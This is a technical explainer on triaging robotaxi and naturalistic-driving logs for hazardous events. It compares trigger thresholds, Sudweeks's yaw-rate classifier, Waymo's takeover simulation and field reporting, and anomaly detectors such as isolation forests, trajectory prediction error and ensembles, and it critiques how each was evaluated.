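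To set their thresholds, the researchers started with very loose ones on the first tenth of the data and had people label every flag. They then tightened each threshold in steps and counted how many valid events were lost. They aimed to miss fewer than 10% of valid events and keep the false-alarm rate under 30%. They couldn't do both, because car drivers brake and steer in more varied ways than the truck drivers they had studied before. They kept misses low and accepted having more false alarms to review.

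This method measures misses only against the loosest setting, so it doesn't count events too gentle for even that setting. Any fleet that copies the method will have the same gap.

Dingus and colleagues expected an analyst to code about four events an hour, because each valid event needed a long list of details about the driver, the road and the other vehicles. At that speed, the invented fleet's 2,000 reviews would take 500 hours, five times the 100 hours estimated earlier at three minutes each. An operator can avoid most of that time by asking reviewers for a quick verdict on every event and full details only for the hazardous ones.

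### A single faulty car can fill the queue

One vehicle in the 100-Car Study produced about 65,000 yaw-rate flags, or 45% of all the flags from the fleet. Sudweeks treated very high counts as a likely sign of faulty hardware or data, since no one swerves that often. If nearly all of that car's flags were false, the yaw-rate trigger produced about 12 false alarms per valid flag on the other cars, compared with 51 across the fleet. Anyone who judged the trigger by the fleet-wide figure might have discarded a useful rule because of one bad sensor.

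In the invented fleet, reviewers opened 2,000 of the detector's flags at random and found about 35 hazards. If a broken sensor on one car added 4,000 harmless flags, they would find about 20 hazards in a random sample of the same size.

Sudweeks dealt with this by excluding every car with 800 or more yaw-rate flags. A fixed cap is easy to apply, but it can also exclude a car whose high count comes from real events. One woman in the 100-Car Study had 4 crashes, 56 near-crashes (7% of the study's total) and 456 incidents in fewer than 20,000 miles. A safer rule for a fleet is to hold back the excess flags from any car far above the norm, review a random handful of them, and inspect the sensor. SHRP 2's yaw-rate trigger also compares each reading with the ones just before it and discards flags where the signal jumps about at random.

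The opposite fault, a dead sensor that produces no flags, is harder to notice because the car looks safe. Dingus and colleagues estimated that smaller failures, such as the loss of one camera or radar, left about 18% of vehicle-weeks with incomplete data. Operators should therefore also check cars with unusually few flags.

### Sudweeks's classifier

Sudweeks then tried to remove false yaw-rate flags with a classifier before anyone watched the video. A sudden swerve and an ordinary manoeuvre can both cross the threshold, but their yaw rates may rise and fall in different patterns, and the classifier used that difference to try to tell them apart.

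Sudweeks first narrowed the data to flags from light vehicles where only the yaw-rate trigger had fired, for two to three seconds, and dropped the cars with too many flags. That left 10,950 flags: 10,330 false alarms, 564 critical incidents, 51 near-crashes and 5 crashes.

Next, Sudweeks turned each set of readings, taken ten times a second, into a smooth curve. Drivers swerve in different directions and at different speeds, so similar manoeuvres can give curves that don't line up. Sudweeks flipped some curves so they all began in the same direction, then stretched or squeezed the curves in time to match their peaks and troughs, and better alignment gave better results.

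The classifier was penalised discriminant analysis, which finds the weighting of points along the curve that best separates two groups, while discouraging weights that change sharply between neighbouring points. Because 94% of the flags were false, a model could reach 94% accuracy by calling every flag false. Sudweeks avoided this by training on a mix in which 58% of the flags were valid and testing on held-out flags that kept the original mix. Repeating the process on 1,000 resampled versions of the data gave a range for each result.

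The classifier removed 42% of the false alarms, with a range of 34% to 49%. Sudweeks's summary says that it kept 81% of the near-crashes. That gives

$$\frac{\text{reviews saved}}{\text{near-crashes lost}} = \frac{0.42 \times 10{,}330}{0.19 \times 51} \approx \frac{4{,}340}{9.7} \approx 450.$$

The detailed results give 83%, which would make it about 500. At three minutes each, 450 reviews come to about 22 hours of work saved for each near-crash lost. Dropping the same share of flags at random would have lost about 21 near-crashes instead of about 10, so the classifier helped, though not dramatically.

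The tradeoff looks worse for a team that also cares about critical incidents. The classifier removed about 96 of them, so it saved only about 40 reviews for each real event of any kind that it removed.

The crash result is too weak to rely on. Sudweeks reports that the classifier kept more than 90% of crashes, but there were only five. Even if it had kept all five every time, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 48%. Resampling the same five crashes a thousand times doesn't add new ones. Sudweeks also suggests testing the method on a different driving study, and a fleet should test it on its own data before letting a classifier discard flags that no one has reviewed.

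Sudweeks suggests that the classifier struggled because the flags came from many different situations and because a successful swerve can look much like normal steering from yaw rate alone. Radar or camera data showing whether there was a vehicle ahead would probably help with both problems. Robotaxis already track nearby road users, so a fleet could add this information more easily than Sudweeks could.

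### Later driving studies and current fleets

SHRP 2 applied about a dozen triggers to 5.5 million recorded trips. By 2016, analysts had confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or about one event for every 1,300 trips. Hard braking was the most productive trigger, as it had been among the large triggers in the 100-Car Study.

The near-crash count has since more than doubled. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) lists about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in SHRP 2. The driving ended in 2013, so the extra events must come from further search and review of the same recordings, or from a change in what counts as a near-crash. Either way, a near-crash rate is hard to interpret without a description of the search that produced it.

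SHRP 2 also collected events from sources other than triggers. Drivers could press a button in the car when something happened, and the car could send a short clip when its motion suggested a crash. Staff at the study's sites passed on crashes that drivers reported, and sometimes spotted fresh damage on a car. Analysts found other events while watching video for different reasons. Reviewers checked the video in every case.

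Thresholds tuned on human drivers may not suit a robotaxi. Dingus and colleagues found that setting triggers separately for each driver greatly reduced false alarms, because what counts as hard braking for one person is normal for another. They projected that such triggers could reject about 80% of false alarms while keeping 72% of near-crashes. Robotaxis running the same software release have in effect the same driver, so they can share one set of thresholds. But a new release may brake earlier or more gently, so the operator should recheck the thresholds when the software changes.

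Robotaxis also need triggers that human drivers rarely need, such as one for stopping where they shouldn't. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software. One covers improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve, including near high-speed roads. Another compares the rate at which the cars break selected traffic rules, measured on the road or in simulation, with a target rate.

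### Takeovers and requests for remote help

When a safety driver takes control, the log includes a flag based on a trained person's judgement. It can mark a danger before the car has braked, swerved or come close to anything. But safety drivers are supposed to be cautious, so many takeovers will prove unnecessary.

Waymo sorts takeovers with counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if the person had not taken over (Waymo, 2020). The simulation starts from the log at the moment of the takeover and lets the driving software carry on. A model of human behaviour predicts how other road users would have reacted. If the simulation ends in a collision, Waymo estimates its severity.

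If a safety driver brakes for the cyclist behind the van, the log shows only a hard stop with no contact. Simulating the event without the takeover might show that the software would have stopped in time, or that it would have hit the cyclist. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* says that the company reported every actual contact, and every takeover that prevented a contact according to simulation, from 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in Arizona in 2019.

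The simulated outcome is only as reliable as the model of how other people react. Waymo acknowledged a fair amount of uncertainty about those reactions, and said that predicting pedestrians and cyclists added more. A team using this method should also send reviewers the takeovers that narrowly avoid a collision in simulation, since a small change in a cyclist's assumed reaction could turn them into collisions.

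A driverless fleet has no one in the car to take over, but it has remote staff. Waymo's cars contact them in unexpected situations, and the staff can confirm what the car has detected, add information or tell it to pull over. They can't drive the car, and Waymo says the cars never need them for anything urgent or critical to safety.

Each request marks a moment when the software had low confidence, so requests are an easy source of candidates for review. Many will be harmless, such as a question about a closed road. Requests also miss cases where the software misreads a scene with high confidence, because it then doesn't ask for help. Reviewers should see the question, the answer and what the car did next, because the hazard may come from a wrong answer.

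How often remote staff step in is not public. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey launched an inquiry into remote staff at seven autonomous-vehicle companies. Markey (2026) told NHTSA in a letter that the companies had refused to disclose this rate. Practices also differ, with each company setting its own limit on connection delay, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. Even if the companies published their rates, they might not be counting the same thing.

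### Reports from riders, staff and the public

People notice hazards that leave no trace in the car's motion, and they can describe why those hazards were dangerous. Their reports can't replace triggers because they include only what someone saw and chose to report. But because the reports come from a separate source, they help check what the triggers missed.

Waymo has the best-documented field safety programme among robotaxi companies. It wrote in 2020 that it collects concerns from employees, riders, the public and suppliers, and gives staff several ways to submit them. On-call engineers review urgent issues at any hour and can keep all or part of the fleet from operating. A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams reviews the incoming information, sends it to the right people for analysis and decides whether to act. The most serious matters go to the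 Waymo Safety Board, a group of senior executives.

The programme was still in place in 2025, when Favarò and colleagues listed field safety as one of the 12 release criteria. They write that Waymo sends each bug found on the road or in simulation to the right team according to the worst harm it could plausibly have caused, its root cause, its effect on the rest of the system and whether it is new. They add that the data behind a criterion may come from manual triage at first and from increasingly automated methods as the process matures.

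The operator has to match an outside report to a driving log before anyone can review the event. A rider's complaint usually comes with a trip record, but a pedestrian may remember only a street and a rough time. The operator then has to find every car that passed, so it has to keep logs long enough to cover late complaints. Once reviewers confirm a hazard, engineers can write a new trigger for it and search past driving logs for similar cases.

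The recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis in June 2026 followed several reported incidents in which the cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. A rule that compares each car's route with known closures would find similar cases, provided the closures are on the map.

### What outsiders can't see

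Public data cover reported crashes much better than the collection of candidate events. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes in NHTSA's reports for four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. It used Waymo's published mileage to estimate about 116 million driverless miles over the same period, or about 5.6 reported crashes per million miles.

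No comparable figures appear to exist for events that didn't end in a crash. Robotaxi companies don't generally publish their trigger thresholds, the number of flags per mile, or the share of flags that people review. Waymo said in 2020 that its specific test scenarios and metrics were proprietary. Favarò and colleagues leave out targets and benchmarks because, they argue, industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use.

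An auditor with access to a company's records can fill much of this gap with one table. For each source of candidates, the table would list the number of flags, the number reviewers opened, the number they confirmed as hazardous, and the number of confirmed events that no other source found. Sudweeks's figures for the 100-Car Study provide most of those columns, and the last column justified keeping the yaw-rate trigger.

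## Score events with anomaly detectors

A trigger either flags an event or doesn't, so it doesn't rank the flagged events for review. Anomaly detectors score every event, which lets a team put them in order. Some detectors score an event by how easily it can be separated from the rest, some by how badly a model predicts or reconstructs it, and others by how far it lies from familiar events.

### Isolation forests

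An isolation forest takes a table with one row per event and one column per feature, such as peak braking or shortest time-to-collision. It splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each event from the rest. Events with unusual values tend to need fewer splits than events with many similar neighbours.

The forest consists of many trees, often 100 to 300. The algorithm builds each one as follows:

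1. Draw a random sample of events. The usual size is 256, the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.IsolationForest*, a widely used implementation.
2. Pick one feature at random, then a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Split the sample into the events below that value and the events above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each group until every event is alone or the tree is eight levels deep.

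An event's path length, $h(x)$, is the number of cuts between the whole sample and the event. If several events still share a group at the depth limit, the software adds the number of further cuts that a group of that size would need on average. The anomaly score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(m)}, \qquad c(m) = 2H(m-1) - \frac{2(m-1)}{m},$$

where $E[h(x)]$ is the path length averaged over all the trees, $m$ is the sample size, and $H(i) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1i$. The quantity $c(m)$ is the average path length if each cut is equally likely to fall in any gap between neighbouring events. An event with exactly that path length scores 0.5, and the score rises towards 1 as the path gets shorter.

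For example, a sample might contain four events in which the cars' hardest braking was 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60 g. If braking is the only feature, the first cut falls at random between 0.10 and 0.60 g.

- In 80% of trees it falls between 0.20 and 0.60, so the 0.60 g event is alone after one cut.
- In 10% it falls between 0.15 and 0.20. The 0.60 g event still shares a group with the 0.20 g event, and a second cut separates them.
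- In the other 10% it falls between 0.10 and 0.15, which leaves three events together. A second cut isolates the 0.60 g event eight times in nine, and otherwise it takes a third, for an average of 2.11 cuts.

The average path length and the score are therefore

$$E[h] = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2.11 = 1.21,$$

$$c(4) = 2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) - \tfrac{6}{4} = 2.17, \qquad s = 2^{-1.21/2.17} = 0.68.$$

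The 0.15 g event has an average path length of 2.89 and scores 0.40. The gentlest event, at 0.10 g, scores 0.48, higher than either of the two middle events, because it lies at an edge of the data. An isolation forest also treats unusually gentle braking as anomalous, so a team that cares only about hard braking would do better to sort by braking force.

With the usual sample of 256 events, $c(m)$ is about 10.2. An event that takes five cuts on average to isolate scores 0.71, and a score of 0.9 requires an average of about 1.6 cuts. The score depends on the features the team put in the table and the other events in the sample.

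The scikit-learn output is the negative of the score above, so the lowest values mark the most anomalous events. A team that sorts the output from highest to lowest would send reviewers the most ordinary driving first.

### Deep isolation forests

A plain forest splits on one feature at a time, so it can miss events whose values are odd only in combination. Suppose a fleet's events are either parking, with low speed and sharp steering, or freeway driving, with high speed and gentle steering. Sharp steering at high speed is dangerous and almost never occurs, but a plain forest can give it a low anomaly score because each value is common on its own. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with two clusters of made-up points. The forest gave low anomaly scores to the empty areas that lined up with one cluster horizontally and the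 other vertically.

Their deep isolation forest first passes every event through a set of neural networks with random weights, 50 in the recommended set-up. Each network combines the original features into a new set of numbers, which ordinary isolation trees then split. A straight cut through these numbers corresponds to a curved boundary through the original features. An event that doesn't stand out in the original features may stand out in some of the 50 versions, which is enough to shorten its average path.

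Nobody trains these networks. Xu and colleagues argue that no single training objective suits every kind of data, and that training would make the 50 versions more alike when the method depends on their variety. They also add a second factor to the score:

$$F(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(m)} \times E[g(x)], \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |x_k - \eta_k|,$$

where $K$ is the number of cuts on the event's path, $\eta_k$ is the position of cut $k$, and $x_k$ is the event's value on the feature that the cut splits. A cut that falls close to the event usually passes through a crowded region, so small distances lower the score. With this factor the score can exceed 1, so a team can't compare it directly with a plain forest's score.

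The deep version beat the plain forest and its other extensions on a collection of 18 datasets, which included data on network attacks and card fraud but none on driving.

### A test on 100 hours of European driving

Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, applied both kinds of forest to 100 hours of test drives on public roads. They cut the recordings into six-second windows, with a new one starting every three seconds, and described each window with seven features. Four of these recorded severe rain, severe sun glare, severe camera blur and the state of the road surface, and a fifth graded lane-keeping. The other two came from formulas:

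$$\text{speed range} = \frac{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}{v_{\max}}, \qquad \text{collision risk} = \frac{1}{\text{TTC}} \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{2.2 - |y|}{2.2}\right),$$

where $y$ is the sideways distance in metres to the other vehicle.

The speed feature sensibly gives 0.67 for slowing from 30 to 10 km/h and only 0.10 for slowing from 200 to 180 km/h. But it gives the maximum of 1 to every window in which a moving car stops, whether for a cyclist or a red light.

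Le and colleagues had no human labels to test against, so they used proxy labels generated by rules. The rules marked a window if its speed range was extreme, if signals appeared together that rarely do (such as severe rain and a dry road), or if risks coincided (such as poor lane-keeping in severe rain). This gave 550 windows, about 2% of the dataset. The team then counted how many of each forest's 100 highest-scoring windows the rules had marked.

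| How the 100 windows were chosen | Matched a rule | Share of all 550 marked windows |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, deep isolation forest | 84 | 15% |
| Highest scores, plain isolation forest | 65 | 12% |
| At random | 12 | 2% |

The paper's discussion of these results states that the deep forest "detects 84% of proxy anomalies", but 84% is its precision at 100. Its recall was 15%, close to the 18% maximum for a list of 100 when there are 550 proxy anomalies to find. A team that mistook the 84% for recall would greatly overestimate how many of its hazards the forest would find.

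A larger problem is that the rules and the detectors use the same seven features. Severe rain on a dry road is rare in the table, so a forest isolates it quickly, and a rule marks it by definition. Most of the rules also combine two features, the pattern that suits a deep forest best. The comparison is therefore evidence that the deep forest is better at finding rare combinations of these features, but much weaker evidence that those combinations are dangerous. Severe rain on a dry road could be a perception error, and an event that the features don't describe, such as passing a stopped school bus, would get neither a proxy label nor a high score.

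A team that has already written the rules can apply them without a detector, so the forest can help only through the 16 windows in its top 100 that matched no rule. Le and colleagues exported video frames from the highest-scoring windows and present three convincing cases, including a sudden stop after the vehicle in front changed lanes without signalling. They don't report how many of the 100, or of the 16, showed real hazards.

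The 12 marked windows in the random row are also hard to explain. If 2% of windows carried a proxy label, a random 100 should contain about two, and the chance of drawing 12 or more is around one in a million. The researchers may have drawn the random windows from a smaller pool with a higher share of marked windows, or they may have used looser rule thresholds for this comparison, since they note that changing the thresholds changes the size of the marked set. The deep forest's list had 42 times as many marked windows as chance would give at a background rate of 2%, but only seven times as many at 12%.

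The size of the dataset is also unclear. One window every three seconds for 100 hours makes about 120,000 windows, but if 550 windows are 2% of the dataset, the total is about 27,500. The researchers sampled windows at random, which may explain the difference.

### Prediction error from a trajectory model

A trajectory model predicts the next few seconds of traffic from each road user's tracked position and speed, and the anomaly score measures how wrong the prediction was.

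Lyu and colleagues built their detector this way with a Transformer, a type of neural network that can relate the movements of several vehicles to one another. For each vehicle $a$ at each moment $t$ they compute a residual, meaning the gap between prediction and reality:

$$e_{a,t} = \lVert \hat{p}_{a,t} - p_{a,t} \rVert + 0.5\,|\hat{v}_{a,t} - v_{a,t}|,$$

where $p$ is the position in metres, $v$ is the speed in metres per second, and a hat marks a predicted value. If a car is 3 metres from its predicted position and 4 metres per second slower than predicted, its residual is $3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5$.

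A scene has up to seven vehicles and 25 predicted moments, giving up to 175 residuals, which must be combined into a single number to rank the scene. Suppose the residuals in a quiet scene are all 0.5, and in another scene a brief swerve raises five of them to 5. Whether the second scene's score reflects the swerve depends on how the residuals are combined.

| Summary of the 175 residuals (illustration) | Quiet scene | Scene with a brief swerve |
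|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the ten largest | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 5 |

The maximum picks up short events best, but a single tracking error can also produce a huge one. Lyu and colleagues reduce that risk by discarding any scene in which a vehicle jumps more than 10 metres between frames. They compared all four kinds of summary, chose the maximum, and then put each scene's maximum into an isolation forest. The forest seems unnecessary, because with one feature it adds little to sorting by that feature and, as in the braking example, can also raise the scores of the smallest values.

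The data came from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle tracks, and consisted of 28,982 five-second scenes from 6,101 tracks on a 640-metre stretch of the US 101 freeway. The model's predicted positions were off by 1.28 metres on average, compared with 1.95 metres for an older type of network.

To test whether the scores were related to physical risk, they compared the ranking with five surrogate safety measures using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two rankings are unrelated. Higher scores go with more risk when the correlation is positive for the first, second and fifth measures in the table, and when it is negative for time-to-collision and the gap ahead.

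| Surrogate measure | Correlation, maximum residual | Correlation, mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh closing ratio | 0.312 | 0.088 |
| Variation in relative speed | 0.298 | 0.194 |
| Shortest time-to-collision | −0.235 | −0.085 |
| Smallest gap along the lane | −0.162 | −0.120 |
| Sideways movement | 0.139 | 0.156 |

All the correlations are in the expected direction, but they are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 10% of the variation in rank. Lyu and colleagues argue that moderate agreement is to be expected, because most surrogate measures consider only two vehicles at a time and miss risks that involve several. They may be right, but a detector that mostly found unusual but harmless events would also correlate weakly with these measures. Only people watching the scenes could tell which explanation is correct.

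The same doubt applies to the paper's main result. The detector flagged 2,832 scenes. The researchers compared these with the scenes flagged by two baselines, a rule that flags any time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds and an isolation forest on four physical measurements. Both baselines also flagged 1,713 of the scenes, the isolation forest alone flagged another 512, and the time-to-collision rule alone flagged another 219. Neither baseline flagged the remaining 388. In the one example the researchers show, a car drifts sideways and the driver behind brakes sharply, but the time-to-collision stays above 1.5 seconds. No one checked how many of the 388 were dangerous.

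The detector flagged only 1,932 of the 3,507 scenes that the time-to-collision rule flagged, so it passed over 1,575 scenes with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. Many of those were probably harmless, since it is hard to believe that 12% of scenes on an ordinary freeway were close to a crash. But a team that replaced the rule with the detector would stop seeing them. The detector flagged 2,832 scenes in total, although the researchers had set it to flag 15% of the 28,982 scenes, or about 4,350. They don't explain the shortfall.

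Detectors that score events by prediction error can miss danger that develops predictably, because the residuals are small. For example, a driver who follows two metres behind a lorry at a steady 25 metres per second is easy to predict.

### Is a stable ranking evidence of a good detector?

Lyu and colleagues also report that their rankings barely changed when they set contamination, the expected share of anomalies, to 10%, 15% or 20%. Kendall's tau compares the order of two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical. The Jaccard index divides the number of scenes on both shortlists by the number on at least one. For the maximum residual, tau was 0.99 and the Jaccard index was 1.00, and every other summary scored above 0.95 on both.

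We can learn very little from these results, because contamination normally has no effect on the ranking. In scikit-learn, the setting only moves the cutoff between normal and anomalous events and leaves each event's raw score unchanged. If the researchers used a similar implementation, near-perfect agreement was almost guaranteed, and it probably fell slightly short of 1 because each run built a new forest with new random cuts.

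A more demanding test would retrain the trajectory model from a different random start, or on another month of driving, and compare the two models' top 2,000 events. A large difference would mean that chance decided much of what reviewers saw, though the test would not show whether the events were hazardous.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. After training on normal driving, it should rebuild normal driving well and anything else badly. The score is the size of the error,

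$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the original recording and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version. The input can be video, tracks or raw sensor readings.

An autoencoder may learn to reconstruct almost anything, including simple anomalies, and so miss them. Guillen-Perez (2026), in *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, calls this the generalisation trap. An autoencoder may also give high scores to harmless novelty, such as a car with an unusual paint job.

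In *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) addressed the paint problem by changing the input. Instead of the colour image, their network rebuilds two maps derived from it, one showing the distance to each part of the scene and the other its motion. On dashcam video, this version reached an AUC of 64.1%, compared with 58.7% for a similar autoencoder that rebuilt the images themselves. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random scores give 50%. Both figures are low, but the improvement suggests that the choice of input matters a good deal.

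A world model, which learns how scenes unfold over time, can also represent normal driving. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) trained one on unlabelled camera and lidar (laser scanner) data and tested it on simulated scenes because staging real anomalies is often dangerous or impractical.

### Distance and density

Neural networks can summarise an event as a list of numbers called an embedding, in which similar events get similar numbers. V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, can supply embeddings for driving clips. The simplest score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar events in a reference set of ordinary driving:

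$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z(x) - z_j \rVert,$$

where $z(x)$ is the event's embedding and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are its nearest neighbours. Xu and colleagues point out that such methods assume anomalies lie far from other data, which fails when the anomalies form a cluster of their own.

A fleet could easily run into that problem if a software fault makes every car pass stopped school buses, because each such event then has many close neighbours and scores as familiar. A team can reduce the risk by building the reference set only from driving that reviewers have already checked, or from earlier software releases than the one it is examining.

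Density methods estimate how probable an event is under a model of normal driving. Guillen-Perez defines the score as

$$A(x, C) = -\log p(x \mid C),$$

where $x$ is a vehicle's path and $C$ is its surroundings, including the map, nearby road users and traffic lights. The less probable the path, the higher the score.

Eight seconds of driving make a path of 160 numbers, so the method first compresses it to 12, which keep more than 99% of the variation. It then uses flow matching, which trains a network to move random points step by step until they are distributed like the compressed paths of human drivers. To score a real path $z_1$, the software runs the process backwards to find the random starting point $z_0$ that would have led to it:

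$$\log p(z_1 \mid C) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_t}\right) dt.$$

The first term is high if the starting point is common. The second measures how much the network's movement, $v$, spreads neighbouring points apart along the way, since spreading makes each path less probable. The method also needs the lane the vehicle ended up in, which the log supplies in triage. Without it, an ordinary left turn could look improbable just because most drivers went straight on.

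Guillen-Perez trained the model on 250,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion data and tested it on 8,856 others. The model reached an AUC of 76.6%, compared with 68.2% for a hard-braking rule. The labels again came from rules, which marked a scene if a vehicle slowed at more than 5 metres per second squared (about 0.5 g) or turned at more than 1.5 radians per second.

The turning rule is suspect. Its threshold is 86 degrees a second, more than ten times the SHRP 2 threshold. A car turning that fast on a circle with a five-metre radius would need more than 1 g of sideways grip, which ordinary tyres don't have, so the rule probably marks skids and tracking errors. Training also gave extra weight to winding and jerky paths so that the model would learn them properly. That should make hard braking look more normal, so the model may have been less able to flag it in the test.

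The most useful result for triage is that the lowest-probability scenes included vehicles cutting corners, crossing lane markings and making illegal U-turns. Braking or swerving triggers would have missed many of these scenes. But one researcher inspected only selected scenes and gave no count of how many were hazardous. The model did not give high probability to any of the rule-marked scenes, and Guillen-Perez proposes using that as a safety threshold. This evidence doesn't justify discarding high-probability events, because the rules covered only violent movements.

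A few known hazards can also guide a density model toward rarer ones. In *A Fast Search Method for Edge Hazardous Scenarios*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) guided a model with a small number of common hazardous lane changes. It found rarer hazardous lane changes faster and more accurately than an unguided version did.

### Ensembles

Each of these methods misses some anomalies, but an ensemble combines several detectors so that one can catch what another misses. Xen, an ensemble by Ji and colleagues, uses video from a single forward-facing camera and combines four scores from three "experts", all trained on normal driving.

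| Expert | What it models | When its score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Scene, by prediction | The next video frame | The real frame differs from the predicted one |
| Scene, by reconstruction | Distance and motion across the image | The rebuilt maps differ from the originals |
| Interaction | The joint movement of two nearby road users | The model can't rebuild how they moved relative to each other |
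| Behaviour | Each road user's future position | Successive predictions for the same moment disagree |

The behaviour expert compares predictions with one another rather than with what actually happened. Forecasts made one second ago and half a second ago will put a car in nearly the same place if it drives steadily, but not if it skids in between. Ji and colleagues scale the disagreement by the height of the car in the image, since a distant car moves only a few pixels even when it spins. Without this scaling, the expert's AUC dropped from 68.4% to 66.7%.

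The four scores have different units, so adding them directly would let the largest dominate. Xen first rescales each one by its behaviour on normal driving:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score on the training data. It then smooths the scores over time with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy readings, and gives the four equal weight in the total.

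The test used 1,490 dashcam clips from DoTA, a public collection of traffic incidents. Each clip contains one incident, and annotators marked its start and end.

| AUC on DoTA | All clips | Camera car involved | Only other road users involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding video frames | 58.7% | 63.9% | 51.2% |
| Predicting video frames | 67.9% | 73.0% | 60.8% |
| Consistency of predicted positions | 65.0% | 64.8% | 65.6% |
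| Best earlier ensemble | 68.4% | 73.4% | 61.3% |
| Xen | 74.4% | 77.3% | 70.6% |

These results support combining methods. Predicting whole frames works better when the camera car is involved, because the entire view changes, while following individual road users works better for distant accidents. When the camera car went out of control, the earlier position-based method had an AUC of 44.1%, worse than chance, because there was often no other road user to track. Xen scored 74.1% on those clips. Adding the interaction expert and then the behaviour expert raised Xen's overall AUC from 69.1% to 72.5% and then to 74.4%.

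A variant reached 75.1% by starting the filter at the first frame, before the experts had enough video to produce real scores. It filled the gap with scores for normal driving, which helps when clips tend to start that way, so 74.4% is the safer figure. The researchers also dropped the common practice of rescaling scores within each clip. Rescaling makes a detector look better than it is by giving every clip a frame with the highest possible score, even though most clips from a real fleet contain no incident.

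A detector with an AUC of about 75% can still miss most hazards when they are rare. If the scores of hazardous and harmless events followed bell curves of equal width, such a detector would place about 14 of the invented fleet's 100 hazards in its top 2,000 events, seven times as many as random review would find.

The comparison is rough because the DoTA test scored individual frames and counted an incident as starting when it became inevitable, often before any contact. Triage is easier because it can use the whole clip and needs only one part of it to stand out. But the test did not measure whether the detector could pick out incident clips from a large number of uneventful ones.

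Disagreement between models can also serve as a score. Bogdoll trained two models on the same task with different learning methods and treated disagreements between them as signs of failure. On real driving data, this exposed systematic failures, most often in situations that looked normal. A fleet could use the same idea to find events in which the car misread an ordinary street. A detector of unusual motion would probably miss these events.

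### Choosing a detector

| Family | Input | What speaks for it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Table of features | Fast, needs no labels, and simple enough for an auditor to recompute a score | Rare combinations of common values |
| Deep isolation forest | Table of features | Finds odd combinations without training a network | Anything the features leave out |
| Prediction error | Tracks of road users | Considers several vehicles at once, and shows where and when the error was largest | Danger that develops predictably |
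| Reconstruction error | Video, tracks or sensor data | Can flag a strange scene even when little is moving | Anomalies the network rebuilds well |
| Distance or density | Embeddings, or paths with a map | Finds smooth driving that few people would do | Faults that recur often enough to look normal |
| Ensemble | Any of the above | Covers more kinds of event | Events that every member misses |

The published results don't show how these families rank, because each test used different data and defined anomalies differently. Xen has the strongest evidence because it was tested on incidents that people had marked in video. The other driving results with figures used labels and comparisons based on rules or motion measurements.

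A plain isolation forest is a sensible first detector because it takes little compute and gives the team a baseline for judging anything more complicated. Prediction error is a natural second choice for a robotaxi fleet, because the cars already track other road users and prediction error uses information that a table of summary features leaves out. To decide whether to keep the second detector, the team can have reviewers look at 100 random events that appear only in its top 2,000 and 100 that appear only in the forest's. If reviewers find hazards in both groups, the team should keep both detectors.

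## Check whether anomaly scores track danger

Most of the evidence for the detectors in the previous section came from rules or motion measurements, and the scores that Lyu and colleagues tested correlated only weakly with surrogate safety measures. Before a team uses such a score to choose what reviewers see, it should check how well the score tracks danger. A detector can give a rare but harmless event a higher score than a familiar danger. A change of camera, city or software can also raise the scores of thousands of events in which nothing unusual happened.

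### Rare but harmless, familiar but dangerous

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) distinguishes whether a model's training data included a driving scenario from whether that scenario could lead to a collision. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Could easily lead to a collision | Unlikely to lead to a collision |
|---|---|---|
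| Missing from the training data | A riderless motorcycle slides across the road | A horse-drawn carriage stands at the kerb |
| Common in the training data | Parked cars could hide a child | Cars queue at a red light |

Reviewers need to see the events in the left-hand column, but an anomaly detector tends to give high scores to those in the top row. It may score the carriage about as high as the motorcycle, and the parked cars about as low as the queue.

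Rarity also depends on whose data the team uses. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one published scheme classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell systems that drive the car only in traffic jams.

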